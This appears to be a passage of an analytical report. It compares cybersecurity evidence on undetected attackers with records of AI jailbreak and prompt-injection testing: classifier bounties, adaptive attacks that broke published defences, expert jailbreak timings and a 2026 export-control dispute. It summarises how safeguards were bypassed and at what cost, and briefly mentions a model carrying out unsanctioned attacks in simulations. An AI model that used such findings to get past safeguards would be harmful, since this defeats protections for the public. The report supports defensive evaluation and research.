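To study flaws that are still secret, researchers need help from someone who keeps them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, used data from a private research group it calls BUSBY. The data covered more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, from 2002 to 2016. Over half were still publicly unknown. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. About a quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years. Once the group found a usable flaw, it typically needed only 22 days to write a working exploit.

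Ablon and Bogart estimated the average lifetime of flaws, many of them still secret, using survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Suppose one flaw becomes public after one year, another after three, and a third is still secret after eight. The average for the two public flaws is two years. A simple survival estimate divides all 12 years of secrecy by the two disclosures, which gives six years. An AI developer that averages how long its banned accounts had been active is making the first calculation, which leaves out the accounts it hasn't caught.

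Ablon and Bogart also measured how often somebody else found and disclosed the same flaw. This happened to about 5.7% of the group's stock in a typical year, less than 1% in a typical 90-day period, and 40% over the whole 14 years. If those rates are typical, paying outsiders to find flaws removes only a few of those a particular attacker holds. However, in her conference talk on *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon (2017) pointed out that the study compared one private collection with public records, and that comparing several private collections would have been better. Two governments could hold the same flaw for years without either disclosing it. She also warned against applying the results to collections unlike this one.

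### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time is how long an intruder is inside a network before somebody notices. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on its 2025 investigations, gives a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. According to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*, a news summary, the median was 146 days in 2015.

Defenders probably deserve only part of the credit for this improvement. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand money, so they have to reveal themselves. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim learned of the attack from the attacker. Across all cases, 52% of victims found the first evidence themselves, 34% heard from an outsider and 14% heard from the attacker.

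Spies have no reason to reveal themselves, and in espionage cases the median time they went undetected was 122 days. The median was the same for North Koreans who had got jobs as IT workers under false pretences. Intrusions involving a backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. The intruders put it on equipment that can't run the usual monitoring software, such as network appliances. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so when they found the backdoor, they could no longer tell how the intruder had got in.

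| Study | Measured from | Measured until | Typical length | What the data leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilge and Dumitraş | First malicious file in the archive | Disclosure of the flaw | 312 days (mean) | Flaws that never became public |
| Ablon and Bogart | The group's discovery of the flaw | Disclosure of the flaw | 6.9 years (mean) | Flaws that other private groups hold |
| Mandiant, all intrusions | Break-in | Detection | 14 days (median) | Intrusions nobody noticed |
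| Mandiant, espionage | Break-in | Detection | 122 days (median) | Intrusions nobody noticed |

The first two rows differ so much partly because Bilge and Dumitraş measured how long attackers had been using a flaw, while Ablon and Bogart measured how long a flaw stayed secret, whether or not anyone used it. Using a flaw leaves evidence that someone may find.

Mandiant's overall median is a poor measure of how quickly companies catch the strongest attackers. It would fall if companies caught criminals faster but spies no faster. It could also fall because spies had become harder to catch, since the statistics exclude undiscovered intrusions.

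### SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their computer networks. Its chief executive said that intruders had broken in as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office. In September 2019 the intruders slipped a small piece of code into an Orion update to see whether it would reach the finished product. It did. After a five-month pause, they returned in February 2020 and prepared an update that contained a backdoor.

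The update SolarWinds sent out that spring came with a notice promising "bug fixes, increased stability and performance improvements," according to WHYY's *A 'worst nightmare' cyberattack*. Customers had little reason to distrust a routine update from a supplier they knew. SolarWinds had also warned them that its products might not work properly unless they exempted its folders from antivirus scans, as Krebs on Security (2020) reported. Nearly 18,000 customers received the update. The intruders then spied on a much smaller number of valuable targets, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*.

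Investigators had already encountered the same hackers without knowing how large the operation was. In late 2019, according to Zetter's *Inside Everywhere All the Time* (2023), Steven Adair, president of the security firm Volexity, was investigating what looked like an ordinary break-in at an American think tank when his team noticed a second group of hackers copying email. Volexity removed them, but they soon returned through a backdoor they had planted three years earlier and never used. "We shut down one door, and they quickly went to the other," Adair says in an excerpt reprinted in Longreads' *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply Chain Hack Ever* (2023).

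In mid-2020 the US Justice Department found intruders on one of its servers. Cybersecurity Help, summarising Zetter's reporting, says that the department, Mandiant and Microsoft all found the attack about six months before the public heard of it, but didn't realise its significance. The investigators suspected that hackers had exploited a flaw in SolarWinds' Orion software, and they pointed the company to a particular file. Its engineers searched their code and found no flaw, and after some weeks the two sides stopped corresponding. The investigators had suspected the right program, but they were looking for a programming mistake, whereas the intruders had added a backdoor. They also didn't know that Volexity had seen a very similar attack.

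The SolarWinds hackers were discovered because they also broke into FireEye, a company that investigates break-ins. In November 2020 FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, detected the intrusion, traced it to SolarWinds' Orion software and told SolarWinds. The hackers had first got into SolarWinds almost two years earlier. According to Pixel Envy's *Inside the SolarWinds Breach*, the victims included nine federal agencies and some large technology and security companies. The US government later identified the hackers as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

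Even after the discovery, the defenders didn't know whether the intruders had gone. The House Oversight Committee (2022) said that agencies were still removing them six months later, and its chairwoman worried that the intruders might still have undetected access.

Investigators in mid-2020 had many unexplained intrusions to deal with, and most suspicions about a supplier are probably never confirmed, so the clues were less obvious then than they look now. SolarWinds was also an exceptional operation, so it is better evidence of what a strong state can do than of what a typical company faces. The number of infected customers, 18,000, is a poor measure of harm because the intruders ignored most of them.

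### What threat reports leave out

Much of what scholars and policymakers know about hackers comes from free reports by security companies. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argue in *A tale of two cybers* that these reports are mainly advertising. A company is more likely to publish a case if the technique is new, the victim is prominent and the attacker is a well-known adversary. Civil society, which includes activists, journalists and charities, can rarely afford to become a customer, and attackers can often hack these groups with cheap and familiar methods.

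The three researchers collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 by companies and 71 by independent research centres. Only 82 of the company reports discussed an attack on civil society, and only 22 made it the main subject. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware, although Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had found signs of spyware operations in 51 countries by 2018.

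Those numbers alone don't prove that the reports are biased, because attacks on civil society might be rare. So the researchers looked more closely at APT28, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. Citizen Lab found that 21% of the targets in one APT28 campaign belonged to civil society, almost as many as the 24% in government. A security company put the civil society share at 36% in another campaign. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and only two gave it priority. Someone who relied on those reports would have thought that the group rarely targeted civil society.

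The independent reports are also biased, since many come from groups that exist to protect civil society, such as Citizen Lab, which Deibert directs. The researchers accept that these reports are not representative either, and use them only to show that the companies leave out some attacks.

Published threat reports may miss the most skilled attackers because nobody has caught them, and they omit ordinary attacks that nobody thought worth publishing. A reader could therefore overestimate how sophisticated the typical attack is and still underestimate the best attackers. AI developers' own threat reports have the same problem, since they too cover only a selection of detected cases.

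Unsophisticated attacks can still do great harm. SecureWorld quotes the researchers' warning that the level of threat does not rise with technical sophistication. A developer that prepared only for sophisticated attackers might overlook someone using an old trick against a person with no defences.

### Working without knowing who is inside

One way security teams deal with attackers they may not have detected is to assume that a breach has already happened. Ablon and Bogart recommend this because defenders can't find every secret flaw, but can limit what an intruder gains by using one. A company might divide its network so that a stolen password opens only one part of it, and keep backups where an intruder on the main network can't delete them. Mandiant advises sending logs to a separate system immediately, because skilled intruders erase the originals.

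Such measures can work against attack methods that nobody has thought of. A barrier between two parts of a network slows down an intruder whether they got in through a secret flaw or by bribing an employee. Assuming a breach makes it less important to estimate how capable the intruder is, but the defender still needs that estimate to decide how strong to make the barrier.

Another practice is threat hunting, in which analysts search for intruders even though no alarm has gone off. They may count how many of the company's computers run each program, then investigate the rarest programs. This suits zero-day attacks, most of which Bilge and Dumitraş found reach very few computers. But most rare programs are harmless, and this method won't flag an intruder who uses the company's own administrative tools, because those tools aren't rare. Mandiant therefore also recommends looking for unusual behaviour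 by authorised users.

A hunt for hidden attackers depends on the quality of the records it uses. Mandiant tells companies to test regularly whether their most important systems produce the logs they expect. This advice could have helped Anthropic during the eleven months when its classifiers logged nothing on its contractors' platforms.

Intelligence agencies have contributed methods for drawing conclusions from incomplete evidence. Heuer's book for CIA analysts, which warned about mirror-imaging, also describes a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list all the plausible explanations and evidence, then assess how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well doesn't help them choose, however impressive it looks. They try to disprove explanations and tentatively keep the one with the least evidence against it.

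The Justice Department's investigators could have listed three explanations: a flaw in Orion, a stolen password and a deliberately altered copy of Orion. When SolarWinds' engineers found no flaw, that counted against only the first. The method would at least have given the investigators a reason to ask about tampering. But it can't supply an explanation that nobody thinks of, so it has the same weakness as the fault trees with missing branches.

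American intelligence analysts also state how confident they are in a judgement, based on how good the evidence is, separately from how likely they think something is. An analyst might think there is a 20% chance that spies are in a network but have low confidence in that figure because half of the network keeps no logs. Another might give the same 20% with high confidence after a thorough search. The first analyst should expect new evidence to change the estimate much more. Someone who has to decide what to do and is given only the 20% figure could not tell these two cases apart.

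### Why many weak defences survive

All these practices cost money, and defenders who always suspect hidden attackers can waste a lot of it. Most people ignore much of the security advice they get and come to no harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains this by attackers' costs. A criminal who attacks a million people needs a method that pays on average. If a few people use their dog's name as a password, the criminal would have to learn the dogs' names of a great many people to rob those few, which would cost more than it earns. Security experts often assume that one weak point is enough for an attacker to get in, which may be true when the attacker is determined to break into one particular account.

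In a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley works through the arithmetic. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and a criminal has to succeed with one target in 20 to make a profit. The criminal needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). A positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. Criminals rarely have such a good sign, so most of the people they could profitably rob escape.

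Attackers also seem to leave most software flaws alone, since defenders know of attacks on only a small share of recorded flaws. A company that expected an imminent attack on every flaw would spend most of its effort on flaws that no attacker is known to use.

That share covers only exploitation that somebody has noticed, and Bilge and Dumitraş found that people had missed zero-day attacks on 11 of their 18 flaws. A defender can also learn little from the share about the total number of attacks. If the number of recorded flaws doubled and the share stayed the same, attackers would be exploiting twice as many flaws.

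Herley's argument also depends on who the victim is. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains that an attacker who puts effort into each victim needs targets that are visibly much more valuable than the rest. An AI developer whose model was very expensive to train is such a target. Attackers who want to spy or cause harm may also accept a financial loss that would deter a thief.

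The cost of an attack can also fall. *Failure got cheap*, by lucavauda, describes a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. If an exploit costs $50,000 and each victim yields $100, a criminal needs 500 victims to break even. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the criminal needs only five. Programs with very few users then become worth attacking, and past experience makes their defences look safer than they are.

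In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) raises a more general objection to arguments about unseen attackers. He points out that people can observe a system failing but can never observe that it is secure, because it might fail tomorrow. If an expert claims that no system is secure without a certain safeguard, nobody can refute the claim, because they would have to show that a system without the safeguard is secure. Herley had used the same six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but an expert could still insist that it was insecure.

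Observations can persuade defenders to add a safeguard but can never prove that one is unnecessary. Similarly, the first successful attack disproves an assumption that attackers can't do something, but defenders who assume attackers can do it won't be proved wrong by any number of years without a known attack. Over time, they may accumulate expensive precautions against attackers who don't exist.

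The suspicion that developers underestimate hidden attackers cannot be disproved if it has no deadline. For example, "Somebody will get past this classifier" can never turn out false. A developer that instead recorded many forecasts like "Somebody will publish a universal jailbreak for this classifier within six months" could find out whether it was usually too hopeful or too fearful. Forecasts about attacks that stay secret are harder to score, even with a deadline.

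### How AI differs

SolarWinds couldn't watch what its update did inside 18,000 customers' networks, and each customer saw only its own. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers is in a better position, because every request passes through its systems. Attackers also have to tell the model at least part of what they want, whereas network defenders usually have to infer an intruder's aims from files and connections.

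A developer that keeps old conversations could therefore repeat Bilge and Dumitraş's study for jailbreaks. When it learned of a new jailbreak, it could search its archive for earlier uses and work out how long people had used it unnoticed. This would be harder than searching for malware, because copies of a malicious file are often identical, while people can reword a jailbreak each time they use it. The developer would also need a long archive. If jailbreaks stayed in use for 312 days on average, a developer that kept conversations for only 30 days would see almost every jailbreak as less than a month old.

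Defenders can also have evidence of an attack without understanding it. The Justice Department's investigators had the right server and a suspicious file but missed the larger operation. An AI developer has to recognise a few dangerous conversations among an enormous number of ordinary ones.

Outsiders may also alert AI developers to attacks less often than they alert Mandiant's clients. A ransomware gang tells its victim about the attack, but has no reason to tell the company whose model wrote the malware. The victim often won't know whether the gang used AI, or which model it used. If about half of hacked organisations need somebody else to alert them, developers who rarely receive such alerts probably miss a larger share of attacks than those organisations do.

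An open-weight model resembles the network equipment where BRICKSTORM went unnoticed for more than a year, because its developer sees none of the requests. But the equipment's owner can install a fix or replace it, while the model's developer can't recall the copies that people have already made. Bilge and Dumitraş could study attacks on private computers because millions of people let Symantec collect data from their machines. No comparable archive exists of how people use open-weight models.

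The evidence from cybersecurity applies most directly to the theft of a model's weights, which is ordinary espionage against an unusually valuable target. Neither Mandiant's 14-day median nor the low share of flaws that attackers exploit should reassure a developer much. The 122-day median for espionage is more relevant, and it covers only the spies who got caught. Assuming that intruders are already inside the network also helps less once they have stolen the weights, because the company can lock them out but can't get the copy back.

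## How have estimates of AI safeguards held up against stronger attackers?

Records of hidden attacks on AI models are scarce, but stronger attackers have tested several safeguards after their makers reported results. The difference between the two sets of results gives a rough idea of how much the makers underestimated attackers.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

In early 2025 Anthropic introduced constitutional classifiers, which are safety classifiers trained on examples that an AI model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a private test of a prototype, in which about 183 of the 405 people invited took an active part. Testers could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent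 an estimated 4,720 hours and sent in 113 reports. No reported method got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

One report seemed to describe a successful jailbreak, but a programming error had let the model keep writing for up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a universal jailbreak because the fault lay in the surrounding software rather than the classifier, though that distinction would not have mattered to an attacker.

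The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. Anthropic built a newer version that refused much less, and judged it about as robust as the prototype because it blocked over 95% of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreaks. On 3 February 2025, the company announced these results in a post, *Constitutional Classifiers*, and invited the public to attack a demonstration system.

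On 3 February, Anthropic announced that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Over the next week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get past its safeguards on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic reported the results on 13 February, judging one of their methods universal and another borderline.

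The public and private results are more consistent than they seem. After 4,720 hours of private testing without a success, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours. The public found one in 3,700 hours, a lower rate that would not have surprised anyone who had used that bound. At the public's rate, the private testers had about a 28% chance of finding nothing. The comparison is rough because the questions differed and the public probably attacked a more permissive version.

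All four successes came in the last two days of the seven-day challenge, so stopping after five days would have given Anthropic another result with no successes. If successes were equally likely on each day, the chance of this timing would be less than 1%. Participants were probably learning from their failures, although a cash prize that Anthropic announced on the third day may also have drawn in more effort.

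### The successor

According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found universal jailbreaks while testing several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic changed the design in response.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the older design with three newer ones. They again paid testers to seek answers to eight forbidden questions. They called an attack high-risk if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The last column of the table counts attacks that got answers this detailed to all eight.

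| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Version built for commercial use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The four testers who fully defeated the older design reported taking 27 hours on average, a figure that excludes the time spent by testers who failed. On the commercial version, testers made about 114 attempts an hour. At that pace, the 695,000 attempts on the older design would have taken about 6,100 hours, or about 1,500 hours for each of the four successes. A developer worried about one talented attacker should therefore plan for about 27 hours, while 1,500 is a better guide to how often a large crowd will succeed.

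Cunningham and colleagues describe the commercial version as the most robust of the four, with the lowest rate of high-risk attacks per attempt. But testers found only one such attack against it, which is very little evidence for a ranking. If it were exactly as weak as the two-stage version, they would still have found one or none about 48% of the time. If it were as weak as the older design, the chance would be about 12%. The new version may well be better, but we can't tell by how much from this test.

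Testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues add that more expert testers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

However, a successful jailbreak may help an attacker less than it appears to. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way therefore gets help from a weaker model. The wide gap between the two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find an attack that lowers the score less.

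### Twelve defences with low failure rates

The people in Anthropic's private test were free to change their approach, but many researchers test a defence with a fixed list of old attacks or an automated attack designed for a different target. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve published defences with attacks fitted to each one. Most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero for attackers, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

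The designers of one defence, Meta SecAlign, had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but in the new tests they succeeded 96% of the time. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four detectors the team tested, still let through 71% of attacks. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who got past every defence they faced. The team compared its automated attack with the contestants on a selected set of scenarios. The automated attack succeeded in 69% of them, and the contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

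Only two of the twelve defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a document or web page to make the model act against its user. Safeguards against misuse have to stop the user instead, so these results are indirect evidence about them, though both kinds of defence depend on a model recognising disguised text.

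Nasr and colleagues also wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, and argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can defeat it in a day. This is a sensible standard for a bank or a government. For a developer worried about novices, a defence that takes a day on a cluster to break might still stop most of them, and the researchers accept that detectors can block unsophisticated attackers.

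### How long experts need

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the Institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. The expert work needed to get help with biological misuse rose from 10 minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later, about a 40-fold increase.

This comparison rests on two models, and the two times measure different things. On the earlier model, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time its discoverer spent. On the later model, the expert had to develop a new attack. If that attack leaked, the next person might again need only minutes. The time increased both because the safeguard was stronger and because no way past it had been published, and a developer controls only the safeguard.

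Other comparisons from the same report vary just as widely. The table shows the time experts needed to develop a strong universal jailbreak.

| What differed | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| The company, for biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| The subject, on the same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Whether anyone could download the weights | 20 minutes (open-weight) | 5 hours (closed) |

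A developer that tested its safeguards only on its best-defended subject could overestimate them on others. The AI Security Institute also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. It attributes differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. The institute's attack times overstate the danger in one respect, because it expects a novice to take far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack. It also counts a request as successful whenever the model complies, even if the answer is inaccurate or a novice couldn't use it.

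In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), the Institute described an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers for $330 and against GPT-5's input classifier for $210. Sharma and colleagues had paid out $95,000 in their private test without receiving a universal jailbreak.

More recent tests of OpenAI's models concern cyberattacks, so their times do not extend the series from the biological tests. The Decoder reports that the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from verifying the final version. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's account, reports that the Institute found universal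 cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and says it mitigated them.

Another group of testers, at the research organisation FAR.AI, got a much more reassuring result. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI had also found none for GPT-5.5. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model at at least about $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and for Claude Fable 5, and under $300 for Grok 4.5 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

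FAR.AI may have found nothing in OpenAI's models because the company had fixed what the Institute reported. But the two groups also attacked in different ways. The $14,000 estimate assumes an attacker who follows FAR.AI's systematic method, and an expert with a better idea could spend much less.

The autumn models are harder to compare. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, calls the model significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company bases this on its own offline tests and on internal and external attacks, but does not say how many hours an outside expert needed to jailbreak it. Some of the tests checked only whether old jailbreaks still worked. The AI Security Institute published findings on GPT-6 Astra later that month, but they covered the model carrying out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, not people jailbreaking it.

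### Do the errors run one way?

The next table compares claims about safeguards with what later or stronger attackers achieved.

| Claim | Later tester | Effort | Result | Time until revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No universal jailbreak for Anthropic's classifiers in an estimated 4,720 hours | The public | About 3,700 hours | One universal, one borderline | 10 days after the announcement |
| The same claim | Paid testers, as Cunningham and colleagues report | 695,000 attempts on their version of the design | Four universal | About a year |
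| No universal jailbreak for the two-stage version in 569,000 attempts | Experts outside the bounty programme | "Substantial effort" and automated tools | Universal jailbreaks | None, since one paper has both results |
| Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeed 2% of the time | Nasr and colleagues | Automated, with no tight limit on computing | 96% | Three months |
| Attacks on most of the twelve defences almost never succeed | Nasr and colleagues | Automated attacks and over 500 contestants | Above 90% for most | From three months to under two years |

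Every revision made the safeguard look weaker, which was partly inevitable. A later attacker can always repeat an earlier attack, so the best known attack on an unchanged safeguard never gets worse. A claimed attack success rate of 2% can also rise by 98 points but fall by only two. The direction of these revisions therefore can't prove that developers are biased.

The public's result on Anthropic's classifiers was consistent with the private test, but the 2% estimate for Meta SecAlign was too low by a factor of nearly 50. Both groups reported what they observed, but Meta SecAlign's designers used fixed attacks, while Anthropic's testers could adapt theirs. Tests with fixed attacks seem to account for the worst underestimates in this record.

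The record is also incomplete, because researchers seldom publish failed attacks. Suppose teams retest 100 defences and break 40 of them. If they publish 90% of their successes and 10% of their failures, readers will see 36 broken defences and 6 that held, so the share broken will appear to be 86% instead of 40%. Nasr and colleagues avoided part of this problem by reporting all twelve of their results, but they chose which defences to retest, and researchers may tend to pick weak ones.

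Developers select in the opposite direction, since they have more reason to publish thousands of hours in which nobody broke their classifier than a test that went badly. Outsiders who find jailbreaks may also struggle to report them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that external researchers need effective channels for this. FAR.AI attacked four models under the same conditions and published the two failures along with the two successes, which makes its comparison more trustworthy on selective publication than a single success or clean test.

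Selective publication matters less when the question is whether a particular safeguard can be broken, because one verified jailbreak shows that it can, however many failed attempts go unpublished. But it matters a great deal when someone uses published results to estimate how a typical safeguard will fare against a typical attacker.

### Do researchers make attacks look too easy?

Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that published studies exaggerate what attackers can do. Zhang says researchers routinely test attacks "under favorable conditions" and hold defences to a much stricter standard. An attack counts as a success if it breaks one version of one model, while a defence has to work against many attacks, on many models, without making the product slow or useless.

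Zhang's main evidence is a count of papers. Across 16 surveys of AI security, Zhang identified 644 different papers about attacks and 518 about defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In 15 other surveys that allowed the calculation, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1.

The ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which surveys are in the sample. Before Zhang removed duplicates, the 16 surveys cited 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.4. One survey of attacks supplied 172 of the attack papers and only 5 of the defence papers, and without it the ratio falls to 1.1. Another survey, about defences with mathematical guarantees, supplied 162 defence papers, and removing only that survey raises the ratio to 1.9. The survey closest to this subject, on safeguards against jailbreaks, cited 58 defence papers and 35 attack papers. Zhang acknowledges that citations in surveys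 don't directly measure how much research exists.

Even a perfect count of papers could not show whether attack studies exaggerate. There could be twice as many attack papers because researchers have found twice as many real weaknesses. Zhang bases the claim about favourable conditions on surveys of attacks other than jailbreaks, such as working out whether a certain record was in a model's training data, or reconstructing that data from the updates a model sends during training. Reconstruction often works best when the model learns from one example at a time, which is unusual in practice.

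Some of it even points the other way. Zhang lists faults from a survey of attack studies, including tests in which the attacker does not adapt and tests without a sufficiently strong adversary. Those faults would make attackers look weaker than they are. But Zhang also mentions a survey which found that some attacks on training data were less dangerous than earlier papers had suggested. In that case researchers had overestimated attackers, and other researchers found the error by studying the attacks more carefully.

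Zhang's argument is partly convincing for jailbreaks. In Anthropic's public challenge, an automatic grader told people at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas somebody building a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the UK Institute unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off certain defences so that the testers could examine the others separately. A criminal would have none of these advantages, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need more hours than the Institute did.

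However, most of Nasr and colleagues' success against MELON, one of the twelve defences, did not depend on inside knowledge. They succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design. Even the lower rate would be alarming for a defence in use.

The testers also had handicaps. Sharma and colleagues paid for answers with half the detail of an unprotected model's, so testers had little reason to look for anything better. The researchers say that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Testers also needed one method that worked on all ten questions to earn the full reward, while a real attacker could use a different method for each. To check for this, the researchers pooled each tester's reports. When they required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, the best tester had answers to six of the ten questions.

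Zhang also points out that companies often keep their defences secret while researchers publish their attacks, so the public record may omit protections that work. This could make outsiders too pessimistic about a company's safeguards, but it is less likely to mislead the company itself, which knows its own defences.

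## What did the dispute over Claude Fable 5 show?

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models because of a jailbreak, and customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks. The people involved mostly agreed on what the jailbreak did but disagreed about how much it would help an attacker, which depends on what attackers can do without it.

### What the tests had found

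Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Fable 5 has extra safeguards so that anyone can use it, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the safeguards against cyberattacks use a probe, which reads the model's internal activity, to screen all traffic and send anything suspicious to a classifier. If the system blocks a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Anthropic expected determined experts to get through eventually, but thought the classifiers would withstand "several days of continuous attack".

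The largest test was a public bug bounty on Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, not on Fable 5 itself. By 5 June, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took roughly 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and two narrow ones, both for simpler tasks that also have defensive uses.

A private bounty on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. If its participants made about 100 attempts an hour, as the public ones did, they spent only 20 hours in total. By the rule of three, 20 hours without a success rules out only rates above about one jailbreak every seven hours. A submission may represent more work than an attempt, so the test may have been stronger than this estimate suggests, but it was clearly much smaller than the public one.

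Participants in both bounties had no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and its normal safeguards. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, got Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The company had developed its method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the final one.

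The UK AI Security Institute made faster progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole one. The Institute was still improving its method when Anthropic released the model. It warned that because its tests were so compressed, these times don't measure how strong the safeguards were.

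Anthropic therefore knew before the release that experts could get some forbidden help quickly. Its summary, that jailbreaking the safeguards was "extremely difficult, though not impossible", fits the results for complete attacks much better than those for single questions.

### Three days in public

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Within days, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past its safeguards using several AI agents. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives.

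Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak. It said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained general, publicly available information. Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, but had not disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the worst dangers. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

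Part of this disagreement is about the definition of "jailbreak". Refusal training is a safeguard, so talking a model out of its refusals is a jailbreak in the usual sense. Anthropic used a narrower definition, which also requires the model's answers to give meaningful help with something dangerous. Under that definition, people must judge what attackers would gain from a method before deciding whether it is a jailbreak.

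On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called government officials about a different method. Sources quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said Amazon's researchers had reached parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including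 Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

### "Fix this code"

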